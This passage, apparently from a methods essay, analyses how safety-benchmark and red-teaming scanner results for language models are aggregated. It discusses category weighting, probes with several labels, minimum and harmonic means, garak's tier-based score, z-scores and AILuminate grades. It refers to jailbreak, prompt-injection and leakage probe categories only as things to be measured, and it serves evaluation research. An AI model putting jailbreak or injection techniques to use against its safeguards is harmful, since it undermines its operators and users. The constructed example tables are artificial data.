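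The method also needs a good measure of distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the user. Choosing one is still a judgement, but it can draw on data about the tasks as well as their names. Similarity is also a poor guide to importance. A hospital may want two kinds of attack on hospitals to count in full even if they closely resemble each other.

### Regrouping a published table

DiagSafe's published table of 11 models by 11 categories can be used to test how much the level of averaging matters in practice. Ranked by the plain mean of the 11 categories, the models range from Qwen3.6-27B, at 8.4%, to Llama 3.3 70B, at 41.7%. Averaging the 34 subcategories with equal weight instead changes no model's rank.

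Merging categories changes the ranks of a few models. In each case below, the merged category's score is the unweighted mean of the original categories' scores.

- Merging cybersecurity with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons swaps GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were less than a tenth of a point apart.
- Merging misinformation with manipulation swaps the two Llama models at the bottom, which were 0.2 points apart.
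- Merging privacy, crime, CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, self-harm and child safety into one category of threats to people and security, with the other five left alone, swaps GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro again. It also puts DeepSeek-V4-Flash ahead of Gemma-4-31B, at 29.1% against 32.3%, when Gemma had led by about two points.

The first five models keep their ranks in all three cases. The last grouping merges the six categories where Gemma beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It was chosen to hurt Gemma, so it shows what a designer could do deliberately rather than what is likely to happen by accident.

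Splitting a category can show how secure each place in the ranking is. For each pair of neighbouring models, the next table gives the smallest number of equal parts into which a single category must be split for the lower model to overtake the higher one. Some of the counts could be slightly off because the published rates are rounded.

| Neighbours, safer model first | Category to split | Parts needed |
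|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-397B | Privacy | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-OSS-120B | Intellectual property | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.6 | Sexual content | 49 |
| Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M3 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 | CBRN weapons | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Intellectual property | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B | CBRN weapons | 12 |
| Gemma-4-31B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Manipulation | 4 |
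| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.1 8B | None | Impossible |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Suicide and self-harm | 2 |

Splitting a category into two, three or four parts is ordinary. DiagSafe's own second level divides CBRN weapons into four and intellectual property into three. In six of the ten neighbouring pairs, a split of that size could reverse the order. Reversing GPT-OSS-120B's lead over Kimi-K2.6 would require splitting sexual content into 49 categories, which nobody would do, so that lead is safe in practice even though GPT-OSS-120B doesn't dominate Kimi. The ranking survived the move to 34 subcategories because nearly every category was split at once and the effects largely cancelled out.

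Benchmarks outside safety show a similar pattern. *GENEB* (2026), which compares 40 models of genetic sequences, averages scores either over 13 equally weighted categories or over all 100 tasks. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.988, and the largest changes in score are mainly among specialised models with uneven results. Even when the correlation across a wide field is high, though, neighbouring models can frequently swap places. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined pairs of language models whose overall accuracy differed by at most five percentage points. The median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the two models typically differed by 4.7 points within a subject category. With gaps that large, a modest change in category weights can easily reverse the order of two closely ranked models.

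Contreras (2025), *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models in ten domains, with at most 25 prompts in each. The domains are nearly equal in size, so averaging over prompts and averaging over domains should give almost the same score, but the list of domains still determines how much weight each type of harm gets. Illegal activities and malicious use are separate domains, while child abuse and animal abuse share one.

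Claude Haiku 3.5 came first, with an average safety score of 86.2%, and the next four models were within a point of it. One plausible change, splitting the privacy and impersonation domain into two equal halves, would leave Haiku in first place, because no other model exceeded its score of 45.5% there. Cohere's Command R came last, at 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation, where the lowest score was 77.3%. At least one higher-ranked model therefore did worse than Command R on misinformation, and would fall below it if that domain had enough weight.

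Contreras also tested whether the models' averages differed by more than chance, treating each model's ten domain scores as ten observations. After correction for multiple comparisons, no pair of models differed significantly. The test treats the ten domains as a sample from all the domains that someone might have chosen, which is a reasonable way to allow for an arbitrary taxonomy. But it is less sensitive than it could be because it does not pair the models' scores by domain. Every model does worse on privacy than on misinformation, and the test treats that shared difference as noise. A paired test might well have found a significant difference between the models at the top and bottom of the table.

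## Tests that carry more than one label

So far, every probe in the constructed example has had one label, but real tests often fit several categories. A persona jailbreak that asks for hateful text is also an attempt to override the model's instructions and a request for harmful content. If a scanner counts a probe in full under each of its labels, every new label increases that probe's weight and reduces the weight of the probes already in the category it is added to.

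The earlier example had four categories: jailbreaks (P1, P2), injection (P3), leakage (P4) and harmful content (P5, P6). An annotator adds P1 and P2 to injection, because both are meant to make the model abandon its instructions, and P1 to harmful content, because the personas are used to request it. Later the annotator notices that many of the encoded requests in P2 are for private information, and adds P2 to leakage.

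| Constructed data | One label per probe | P1 and P2 also under injection, P1 also under harmful content | P2 also under leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weight of P1 | 12.5% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Effective weight of P2 | 12.5% | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Effective weight of P3 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Effective weight of P4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Effective weight of P5 | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
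| Effective weight of P6 | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Model A | 27.5% | 21.7% | 17.9% |
| Model B | 16.3% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| Model C | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Model B falls from safest to least safe. The final change, to one label on one probe, moves Model A from last place to first. The combined weight of the two jailbreak probes rises from 25% to 62.5%. P3 keeps its original label but loses two thirds of its weight because it now shares the injection category with the two jailbreak probes.

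The effect of a single label is easy to calculate. Suppose category $d$ has weight $w_d$ and contains $n_d$ probes with a mean failure rate of $s_d$. Adding a probe with failure rate $f_p$ changes the overall score by

$$\Delta S=w_d\,\frac{f_p-s_d}{n_d+1}$$

When P2 joins leakage, $w_d$ is 1/4 and $n_d$ is 1. Model A's score changes by 1/4 × (10 − 40)/2 = −3.75 points and Model B's by 1/4 × (30 − 10)/2 = +2.5 points. A new label therefore helps a model that does better on the added probe than on the rest of the category, and the effect is largest in categories with few probes.

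Pooled averages have the same problem if an analyst adds up the prompts listed under each category. By the last step, P1 and P2 each appear in three categories, so 1,000 prompts become 2,200 entries. Model A fails on 13.6% of the entries and Model B on 26.8%, but their true pooled failure rates are 18% and 23%. The copies also make these rates look too precise. An analyst who treated all 2,200 entries as separate tests would calculate a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for Model A. The correct figure is about 1.1, because three copies of a response provide no more information than one.

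### How scanners group labelled tests

garak stores its labels as tags, and a probe can have any number of them, including none. One role-play probe in garak asks for Windows product keys. It has four tags from four schemes, among them OWASP's list and the taxonomy of AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database. Tags from different schemes don't cause double counting, because the user of garak picks a single scheme for grouping a report.

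A probe with two tags from the same scheme can be counted twice. For example, garak, the scanner built by Derczynski and colleagues, has a probe that checks whether a model will reproduce the signature of a standard antivirus test file. The probe has tags from AVID's taxonomy for both information leaks and adversarial examples. garak's maintainers explain how to choose the scheme, but in their configuration and reporting guides they do not specify whether such a probe appears under both headings, or where a probe goes if it has no tag in the chosen scheme. Readers can check by looking for the probe in a finished report.

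The consequences also depend on how category scores are calculated. The dilution in the constructed example occurs only with an average such as the mean. By default, garak uses the minimum, so a bad result under a second heading can lower that category's score, but a good one has no effect.

Giskard, another scanner that Brokman and colleagues compared, has an explicit rule in *What the Scan Looks For*. A test with two tags of the chosen type appears in both groups, so the group counts can add up to more than the number of tests. For example, Giskard's quality scan, which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's documents, groups tests by the part of the system that might be at fault: the model, the component that retrieves documents, or the conversation history. Two of its five kinds of question point to two parts each, so a scan with ten questions of each kind would produce 70 entries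 from 50 questions.

Giskard puts tests without a tag in an unnamed group. A tool that left them out could change a ranking as easily as double counting does. Suppose someone groups the constructed results by a taxonomy of harmful text, which has no category for prompt injection (P3) or leakage (P4). Model A scores 23.3% and Model B 18.3% if the report puts those two in an "other" category, but A scores 15% and B 22.5% if it omits them.

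### Why labels overlap

Many schemes include both techniques and harms as categories. A technique is a way of delivering a request, such as a persona or an encoding, and a harm is the result the attacker wants, such as hateful text or leaked data. A disguised harmful request involves both, so it fits two categories in any scheme that mixes them, however carefully the annotators read it. The antivirus probe's two AVID tags are an example, since a leak is a harm and an adversarial example is a technique.

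Giskard's three threat types mix a technique, prompt injection, with two results, harmful content and unauthorised advice. Giskard avoids double labels by putting all its multi-turn jailbreaks under harmful content. garak's default grouping by module also mixes techniques and results, with modules for encodings and personas, which are techniques, beside one for malware, which is a result. The maintainers now want to separate the two, and garak's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to name new probes after the technique and leave out the attack's goal.

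That separation helps, but techniques also overlap with each other. NVIDIA, the chip company that hosts garak's code, notes in an article on red teaming that a single input may use several techniques.

Harms can also occur together. A message that threatens a religious minority is both hateful and violent, so either label alone would be incomplete. GuardZoo, the dataset introduced in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, has 32,460 samples and 15 categories of unsafe content. About 35% of its unsafe examples belong to more than one category. Because each of those is counted at least twice when the category counts are added up, the total is at least 1.35 entries per unsafe example, and examples with several labels make up at least 52% of the entries.

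The 35% is specific to this taxonomy. GuardZoo started with 19 categories and merged some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. The share would probably have been higher with the original 19.

Disagreement between annotators can also produce several labels for a test, even when it has only one clear harm. GuardZoo used three language models from different companies to label every sample. It accepted their labels only if all three agreed on whether the sample was unsafe and on its exact categories, which happened for 20,133 samples, or 62%. Human annotators decided the other 38%. Some of those disputes were about whether a sample was unsafe at all, so the 38% overstates how often the models confused categories.

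A team that settled such disputes by keeping every suggested label would give extra weight to tests whose labels are in doubt. Relabelling a sample of the tests can help distinguish the two cases. A second group of annotators should find both harms in the threatening message, but they probably won't repeat a label that only one annotator in three chose.

Even a dataset with one label per prompt can count a subject twice if its categories overlap. Zhu and colleagues combined the taxonomies of three earlier benchmarks and noticed that defamation appeared in two of their seven top-level categories. Under human rights it mostly means slander against a person, and under malicious use it usually means slander against an organisation such as a company. Each prompt is counted only once, but a model that is weak on defamation loses points in both categories. Whether that is a fault depends on whether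 the two kinds of slander deserve separate attention.

### Counting a test once

The next table shows several remedies applied to the constructed example as it stands after the last step. At that point, P1 has the labels jailbreak, injection and harmful content, and P2 has the labels jailbreak, injection and leakage.

| Constructed data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count under every label | 17.9% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
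| One primary label | 23.3% to 27.5% | 16.1% to 18.8% | 20.0% |
| Fractional count, equal categories | 22.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Each probe once in the total | 23.3% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Each prompt once in the total | 18.0% | 23.0% | 20.0% |

With a primary label, each test counts only in the category that fits it best. P1 and P2 have three candidate labels each, which gives nine combinations. Model B is the safest and Model A the least safe in all nine, so A's lead under the full count came entirely from counting tests more than once. The ranking could easily be less stable on other data, since moving a test between categories also changes the weights.

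Giving each test a primary label is simple, and the category counts add up correctly, but readers lose the other labels. If P2 counts only as a jailbreak, someone who looks up leakage sees a 10% failure rate for Model B and doesn't learn that it fails on 30% of the encoded requests. The choice of primary label can also be arbitrary, especially when one candidate is a technique and another is a harm.

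Fractional counting keeps all the labels but divides the test between them. If probe $p$ has $m_p$ labels, it counts as $1/m_p$ of a probe in each of its categories. The score of category $c$ becomes

$$s_c=\frac{\sum_{p\in c} f_p/m_p}{F_c},\qquad F_c=\sum_{p\in c}\frac{1}{m_p}$$

In the injection category, P1 and P2 now each count as a third of a probe, and P3 counts as a whole one. Model A's injection score is (10/3 + 10/3 + 40) ÷ (5/3) = 28%, compared with 20% under the full count.

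This does not make the probes equal, however. If the four categories still have equal weight, P1 and P2 together determine about 45% of the overall score, because they have the jailbreak category to themselves and add to three others. Models B and C come out almost level, with B behind by 0.04 points. To give all $N$ probes the same influence, the designer must also weight each category by the fractions it contains, $F_c/N$. The category totals then cancel:

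$$\sum_c\frac{F_c}{N}\,s_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p f_p\sum_{c\ni p}\frac{1}{m_p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p f_p$$

The result is the plain mean over probes, 23.3% for Model A and 18.3% for Model B. The labels no longer affect the total, so the designer could have left out the fractions.

Within a category, fractional counts suit some kinds of overlap better than others. When it is unclear in a Giskard test whether the model or the document retriever caused an error, counting half for each fairly reflects the doubt, although equal halves are still a guess. But a response that is both hateful and violent is a complete example of each, so halving it understates both. Fractions also mean that adding a leakage label to P2 reduces how much P2 counts under injection, even though nothing has changed there.

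The last two rows of the table separate the total from the categories. Each probe or prompt counts once in the overall score but can appear under as many headings as readers find useful. Garak's overall score already works roughly this way. It groups results by priority levels that the maintainers set and doesn't use the taxonomy tags, so retagging a probe doesn't change the score. However, it counts each probe-detector pair separately, so a probe with several detectors has more influence.

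This is probably the safest remedy when a report needs a single number, because adding a label cannot change the ranking. But readers can no longer reconstruct the total from the category scores, and the taxonomy no longer prevents a large family of similar tests from dominating that total. The designer must also choose whether to count each probe once or each prompt once, which is the same choice as between the category average and the pooled average.

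### A table of techniques and intents

If most of the overlap comes from mixing techniques with harms, a taxonomy can put them on separate axes. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a new kind of probe that separates them. An ordinary garak probe tries to produce one fixed behaviour, which the maintainers call its intent. An "IntentProbe" applies one technique to many intents, which the user can select from a typology. In July 2026, the maintainers described the feature as experimental and incomplete.

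From these results, garak builds a table with a row for each technique and an entry for every intent tested with it. The techniques come from a catalogue in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a study of how people red-team language models, and the rows stay the same whichever taxonomy the user picks for the rest of the report.

Putting the six constructed probes into such a table requires a few more assumptions. Suppose the personas (P1) are used to request harmful content, the encoded prompts (P2) request private information, and P3 is meant to make the model ignore its operator's instructions. P4, P5 and P6 contain direct requests.

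| Constructed data: failure rates of A and B | Harmful content | Leakage | Ignoring instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 10%, 30% (P1) | not tested | not tested |
| Encoding | not tested | 10%, 30% (P2) | not tested |
| Override attempt | not tested | not tested | 40%, 10% (P3) |
| Direct request | 20%, 15% (P5, P6) | 40%, 10% (P4) | not tested |

Each probe now has exactly one place. In the leakage column, Model A reveals private information more often than Model B when the request is direct and less often when it is encoded, a difference that an average would hide. The row for direct requests also provides a baseline, and garak's maintainers argue that an attack is informative only if one knows how the model behaves without it, since a model that already complies with a plain request doesn't show a weakness to the disguise by complying with a disguised one.

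The gaps matter if someone wants an overall score. Averaging the tested cells in each row and then the four rows gives Model A 22.5% and Model B 20.6%, so Model C, at 20%, is the safest. Averaging by column first gives A 26.7% and B 17.5%, which puts B ahead of C. With all $T$ techniques tested against all $H$ intents, and equal weights throughout, the two methods would agree:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_h f_{th}\right)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_{th}\right)$$

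Filling every cell takes many prompts, and some combinations may make little sense. Dividing 1,000 prompts equally among the 12 cells would leave about 83 in each, so a failure rate of 20% in one cell would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The test's designers also still choose the rows and columns, so splitting personas into four techniques would raise their share of the total, as it did in a one-way taxonomy.

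garak's version has further limits. Only the new type of probe supplies results for it, and the persona probe that the maintainers use as their example is off by default. Each cell still counts a response once per detector. A probe with two technique tags could presumably still appear in two rows. On the other hand, garak gives no score to an intent for which the model never produced a usable response, and so keeps it distinct from a pass. In Giskard's grouped report, a threat type with no tests looks the same as one in which every test passed.

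## Minimums, means, grades and relative scores

Even if every probe has one label and a category to itself, the formula that combines the results can change how the models rank. garak offers six formulas for scoring a group of probes: the mean, median, minimum, lower quartile, mean minus standard deviation, and proportion passing. Its overall score uses a seventh, the harmonic mean, which is the number of results divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

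The next table applies all seven to the constructed example, counting each probe once. The figures are based on pass rates, so the minimum is a model's pass rate on its worst probe. About a quarter of the results lie below the lower quartile, and the standard deviation measures how widely the results spread around their mean.

| Constructed data: pass rates | Model A | Model B | Model C | Safest first |
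|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.7% | 81.7% | 80.0% | B, C, A |
| Median | 80.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | B, then A and C level |
| Harmonic mean | 74.5% | 80.6% | 80.0% | B, C, A |
| Lower quartile | 65.0% | 72.5% | 80.0% | C, B, A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 64.2% | 72.7% | 80.0% | C, B, A |
| Minimum | 60.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | C, B, A |
| Share of probes with a pass rate of 75% or more | 67% | 67% | 100% | C, then A and B level |
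| Share of probes with a pass rate of 85% or more | 33% | 50% | 0% | B, A, C |

Model B does better than Model C on three probes and worse on two, and has the higher mean. Model C has the higher minimum because none of its results is bad. Which measure is more useful depends on who causes the failures. The minimum matters more for an attacker who can look for a weak spot and keep using it, while the mean is closer to what ordinary users experience.

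The last two rows show how much a cut-off can matter. C has an 80% pass rate on every probe, so it drops from first to last when the required pass rate rises from 75% to 85%.

### The worst result in a group

garak's maintainers made the minimum the default "to avoid obscuring important failures", as garak's reporting guide puts it. They also advise against the mean and the median because these hide a lot of information. Model A illustrates the concern, since its mean pass rate of 77% conceals the fact that 40% of prompt injections succeed.

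Another advantage of the minimum is that, if a report takes it at every level, the grouping of probes doesn't affect the overall score. That score is always the lowest probe score, so merging two categories, adding a level, giving a probe a second label or listing it twice doesn't change it. By this measure, the constructed models rank C, B, A under every grouping in the last two sections.

Averaging the group minimums removes this protection. With the four categories used earlier (jailbreaks, injection, leakage and harmful content), the averages are 72.5% for A, 82.5% for B and 80% for C. With three categories (persona jailbreaks, encoding jailbreaks and "other"), they are 80% for A, 73.3% for B and 80% for C. Model B drops from first to last because splitting its two weak probes into separate categories makes both of them count towards the average instead of one.

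The minimum also makes large categories look worse. If each probe has an independent chance $p$ of getting a failing grade, the chance that a category of $n$ probes shows at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 10%, a category with two probes shows a failing grade 19% of the time, and a category with ten shows one 65% of the time. Someone looking for a model's weakest area will therefore tend to find the area with the most probes. Real probes in the same category often fail together, which reduces the effect.

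Noise has a similar effect even if no probe is harder than another. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 20% on every probe and each probe has 100 prompts. The worst measured failure rate will be about 22% on average in a category of two probes and about 26% in a category of ten. Splitting one probe into several also usually lowers the minimum, because the model will happen to do worse on some part than on the whole.

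### Between the mean and the minimum

The mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all belong to one family. For positive pass rates $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the power mean is

$$M_r=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Setting $r=1$ gives the mean and $r=-1$ gives the harmonic mean. Lowering $r$ makes bad results count more heavily, and the average approaches the minimum as $r$ falls towards minus infinity. Model B is ahead of Model C at $r=-1$ and still just ahead at $r=-2$, but C leads from $r=-3$ downwards, so the ranking depends on the designer's choice of $r$, which the responses don't determine.

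With the harmonic mean, a small improvement on a probe with pass rate $x$ raises the overall score in proportion to $1/x^2$. One more percentage point on Model A's injection probe, where it passes 60% of the time, raises its score 2.25 times as much as one more point on persona jailbreaks, where it passes 90%. HiveTrace's *Methodology*, for a leaderboard of filters that screen prompts, uses the harmonic mean to combine datasets within a group so that easy datasets cannot hide a poor result on the same topic.

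However, unlike the minimum, the harmonic mean doesn't remove the effects of the taxonomy. It is the reciprocal of an ordinary mean of reciprocals, so category sizes and levels still influence it through the same weights as before.

The mean minus the standard deviation has a more serious defect. It penalises variation even when an unusually good result causes it. A model with a pass rate of 80% on five probes and 100% on the sixth dominates Model C, but it scores 83.33 − 7.45 ≈ 75.9%, while C scores 80%. None of the other formulas in the table can rank a model below one it dominates.

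### How garak calculates its overall score

A garak maintainer proposed the overall score in August 2025, and the project merged it on 28 January 2026. The maintainers call it the Tier-Based Score Aggregate, or TBSA. According to garak's guide, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Each combination of a probe and a detector gets two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one for its pass rate and one for how that pass rate compares with other models'.
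2. The lower of the two grades becomes the grade for that combination.
3. The combinations go into tiers according to the importance of the probe, and only Tiers 1 and 2 count.
4. Each of those tiers gets the harmonic mean of its grades.
5. The overall score is the weighted mean of the two tiers, with Tier 1 counting twice as much as Tier 2, rounded to one decimal place.

If $g_i$ is the lower grade for combination $i$, and tier $t$ has $n_t$ combinations, the score before rounding is

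$$T=\frac{2H_1+H_2}{3},\qquad H_t=\frac{n_t}{\sum_{i\in t}1/g_i}$$

The maintainers wanted a model with more variable results to score lower than a steadier model with the same average, and they wanted serious failures to stay visible. The harmonic mean serves both aims well. The maintainers take the lower grade in step 2 because they think any other choice would conceal important failures.

The tiers are a second taxonomy, in which garak's maintainers sort probes by importance. Tier 1 contains probes where either a low pass rate or a poor comparison with other models may be a problem. Tier 2 contains those where only a poor comparison may be a problem. Tier 3 is for probes that matter in particular settings, and Tier 9 is for those that are duplicated, outdated, erratic or not adversarial.

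The guide to the tiers gives priority to probes that reveal a security risk, especially one that depends on a common setup, and to probes that test resistance to attack. By those principles, persona jailbreaks generally belong in Tier 1, malware generation in Tier 2 and encoded prompts in Tier 3. A probe like P2 in the constructed example would then not affect the overall score, although it has a sixth of the weight in a plain mean of the six probes.

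The 2:1 weighting applies to whole tiers. If all the grades are equal, a Tier 1 result has weight $2/(3n_1)$ and a Tier 2 result has weight $1/(3n_2)$, so the Tier 1 result counts for more only if $n_1<2n_2$. With 60 results in Tier 1 and 20 in Tier 2, each Tier 2 result would count 1.5 times as much as each Tier 1 result.

The number of probes within a tier matters too. Suppose, in another constructed case, that there is only one tier with four results. One model has grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another has 3, 3, 3 and 3. The plain mean would favour the first model, by 4 to 3, but the harmonic mean favours the second:

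$$\frac{4}{\frac15+\frac15+\frac15+\frac11}=2.5\qquad\text{against}\qquad\frac{4}{\frac13+\frac13+\frac13+\frac13}=3$$

Now someone adds three more probes, and the first model scores 5 on each while the second scores 3. The first model's overall score rises to 7 ÷ (6/5 + 1) ≈ 3.2, which puts it ahead of the second model, still at 3. The first model's serious failure is still there, but more good results outweigh it. If the new probes were variations on a test that the first model already passed, the reversal would come entirely from how the test suite grew.

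The garak proposal acknowledges that the score depends on the mix of probes and detectors in Tier 1. The maintainers would prefer to balance the results by technique and impact instead of by the number of probe-detector combinations. At the time, they thought their lists of techniques and impacts were not good enough, and that uniform weights were the only reasonable choice for the time being. garak's newer table of techniques and intents could be used to group the results, but the published formula for the overall score still counts combinations.

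Garak's developers refused to express the score as a percentage because 100% would sound like a guarantee of security, which a scan can't provide. They expect that the same model will probably score worse as new versions of garak appear. The tool prints a checksum with each score, and scores with different checksums are not comparable.

A low pass rate on Tier 2 probes isn't supposed to matter much by itself, yet step 2 can lower a grade because of it. The maintainers listed this as an open question in the proposal and suggested using only the relative grade as a possible answer.

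### Scores relative to other models

garak's relative grade comes from a z-score. If a model's pass rate on probe $i$ is $x_i$, and a set of reference models has a mean pass rate of $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ on that probe, then

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A z-score of +1 means that the model did one standard deviation better than the average reference model. Garak's *Calibration* says that the maintainers look for recent reference models in three size ranges, take at most two from any provider, and prefer models with downloadable weights because these are easiest to test. They also try not to change the set too often, since a new set makes old results hard to compare.

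Relative scores help when a raw pass rate is hard to interpret. If every good model passes a probe only 30% of the time, a pass rate of 45% is impressive by current standards, though the model is still easy to attack. Conversely, a model with a 97% pass rate gets a poor z-score if nearly all the reference models reach 99%.

The boundaries between relative grades make the second case common. garak grades the bottom 15% of results as terrible, the middle 10% as average and the top 15% as great. A z-score below −0.125 gets a failing grade of 1 or 2. If results follow a normal distribution, 45% of models get a failing grade on any given probe, however safe they are in absolute terms.

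Because garak keeps the lower of the two grades, a perfect pass-rate grade can't offset a failing relative grade. Suppose a model gets a pass-rate grade of 5 on every probe, and its z-scores vary from probe to probe just as the reference models' do. Over many probes, about 15% of its final grades will be 1s, 30% will be 2s, 10% will be 3s, 30% will be 4s and 15% will be 5s. The harmonic mean of those grades is about 2.3. A model can therefore get a low overall score for performing about as well as the reference models, even if it rarely fails.

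A designer might avoid grades and average the z-scores directly. The difference between two models, with pass rates $x_i$ and $y_i$, is then

$$\bar z_x-\bar z_y=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i-y_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The reference means cancel out, but the standard deviations remain. Each probe has a weight proportional to $1/\sigma_i$, so a probe counts for more if the reference models had similar scores on it.

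In the constructed example, suppose the reference models average an 80% pass rate on every probe, the same as Model C. The two reference sets below differ only in how much their models' pass rates vary on the jailbreak probes.

| Constructed data: mean z-score | Standard deviation of 10 points on every probe | 4 points on P1 and P2, 10 points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Model B | +0.17 | −0.33 |
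| Model C | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order reverses completely, although the responses of A, B and C and the means of the reference models are unchanged. With garak's grades, the reference means also matter, because they determine which side of a grade boundary a model falls on.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that differences in scale can let a single task dominate a plain average. Dividing by the standard deviation among reference models corrects for that. But this standard deviation is weak evidence of how harmful a failure is, and when it is very small, a one-point difference can become an enormous z-score. garak's maintainers limit this effect by setting a minimum standard deviation.

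### Letter grades and a moving reference

AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, also scores models relative to others, but it reports the result as one of five named grades. Its chat benchmark covers 12 hazard categories. The grade depends on the percentage of responses that break the benchmark's rules, divided by the percentage for a reference system:

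| AILuminate grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% of responses or fewer |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

MLCommons builds the reference from the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, using the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). At least two such models therefore always get a grade of Good or better.

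The overall grade avoids several of the problems described so far. It pools all responses and divides the total by the reference once, so it can't reverse the order of two systems' pooled failure rates. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says the official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard in each language, so the pooled average equals the category average. Each prompt also belongs to only one category.

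Cut-offs still cause problems near the boundaries. Suppose the reference violates the rules in 2% of responses. Systems at 2.9% and 3.1% would get Good and Fair respectively, though with 12,000 prompts the difference between them is smaller than its standard error. A system at 1.1% would also get Good, although the one at 2.9% has almost three times as many violations. Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini both get Good on MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, but the grade is wide enough to include models that differ by that much.

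Ghosh and colleagues also expect the automated judges' mistakes to cause more error than sampling noise, and warn that a system's error band can cover several grades. The judges err towards calling responses unsafe, but they do so for the reference too, so the division removes much of that bias.

An unchanged system can receive a different grade. If the reference improves from 2% to 1%, a system that stays at 2% drops from Good to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, because they want expectations to rise as small open models get safer. A grade is therefore meaningful only alongside the version of the benchmark that produced it.

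The grades for individual hazards need more care to interpret because each hazard has its own reference score. Suppose the reference fails on 0.2% of prompts about weapons and 10% of those about specialised advice. One system fails on 0.7% and 9%, so it gets Poor for weapons and Good for specialised advice. Another fails on 0.2% and 14%, and gets Good for both. The second system has better grades, but its average failure rate across the two categories is 7.1%, compared with 4.9% for the first.

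Averaging those grades would give extra weight to the categories where the reference does well. That might be welcome for weapons, where failures are severe, but the weight would come from the performance of two small models, so a trivial hazard that they happened to handle well would get extra weight too.

MLCommons is also drafting a jailbreak benchmark that measures resilience as the decline from a system's own normal safety to its safety under attack. A system whose failure rate rises from 30% to 40% would then seem more resilient than one whose rate rises from 5% to 25%, even though the first system fails more often in both conditions. Readers would need the failure rate under attack as well as the decline.

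### Rules that use only rankings

Some leaderboards discard the scores and use only the order of the models on each test. The usual method is the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged across tests. This avoids disputes about how to scale the scores, because beating another model by one point or by 30 counts as one win.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from 1950 about voting, applies to such rules. Zhang and Hardt adapt it to benchmarks, again with tests as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no rule that turns the tests' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

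- it works for every possible combination of rankings;
- if every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too;
- no single test always decides the overall order;
- the overall order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover means, minimums or z-scores from a fixed reference set, because these use the scores themselves. Adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. If the reference set consists of the models on the leaderboard, however, a new model changes the standard deviations and can reverse the order of two others, for a reason unrelated to the theorem.

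The mean win rate violates the fourth condition. Among the three constructed models, with ties not counted as wins, Model B wins 6 of its 12 comparisons and Models A and C win 4 each. Adding two weak models that fail on 25% of the jailbreak prompts and 50% of everything else reverses this order. A and C beat both new models on every probe, but B loses to them on the two jailbreak probes. A and C now win 16 of 24 comparisons each and B wins 14, so B drops from first to last of the original three, even though the test results for A, B and C have not changed.

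Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found similar reversals in published results. They ranked language models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects by accuracy, response time and response length, and combined the three by average rank. In 44 subjects, adding one model could change the order of two others. In world history, for example, adding the least accurate model put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

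Deciding each pair of models by majority vote satisfies the fourth condition, but it can produce a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The same team found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures. Cycles cannot occur if the measures' rankings have certain kinds of structure, such as a single ordering of the models along which each measure has one peak. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the rankings had that structure in every subject. A safety team could run the same check on its probes before relying on majority votes.

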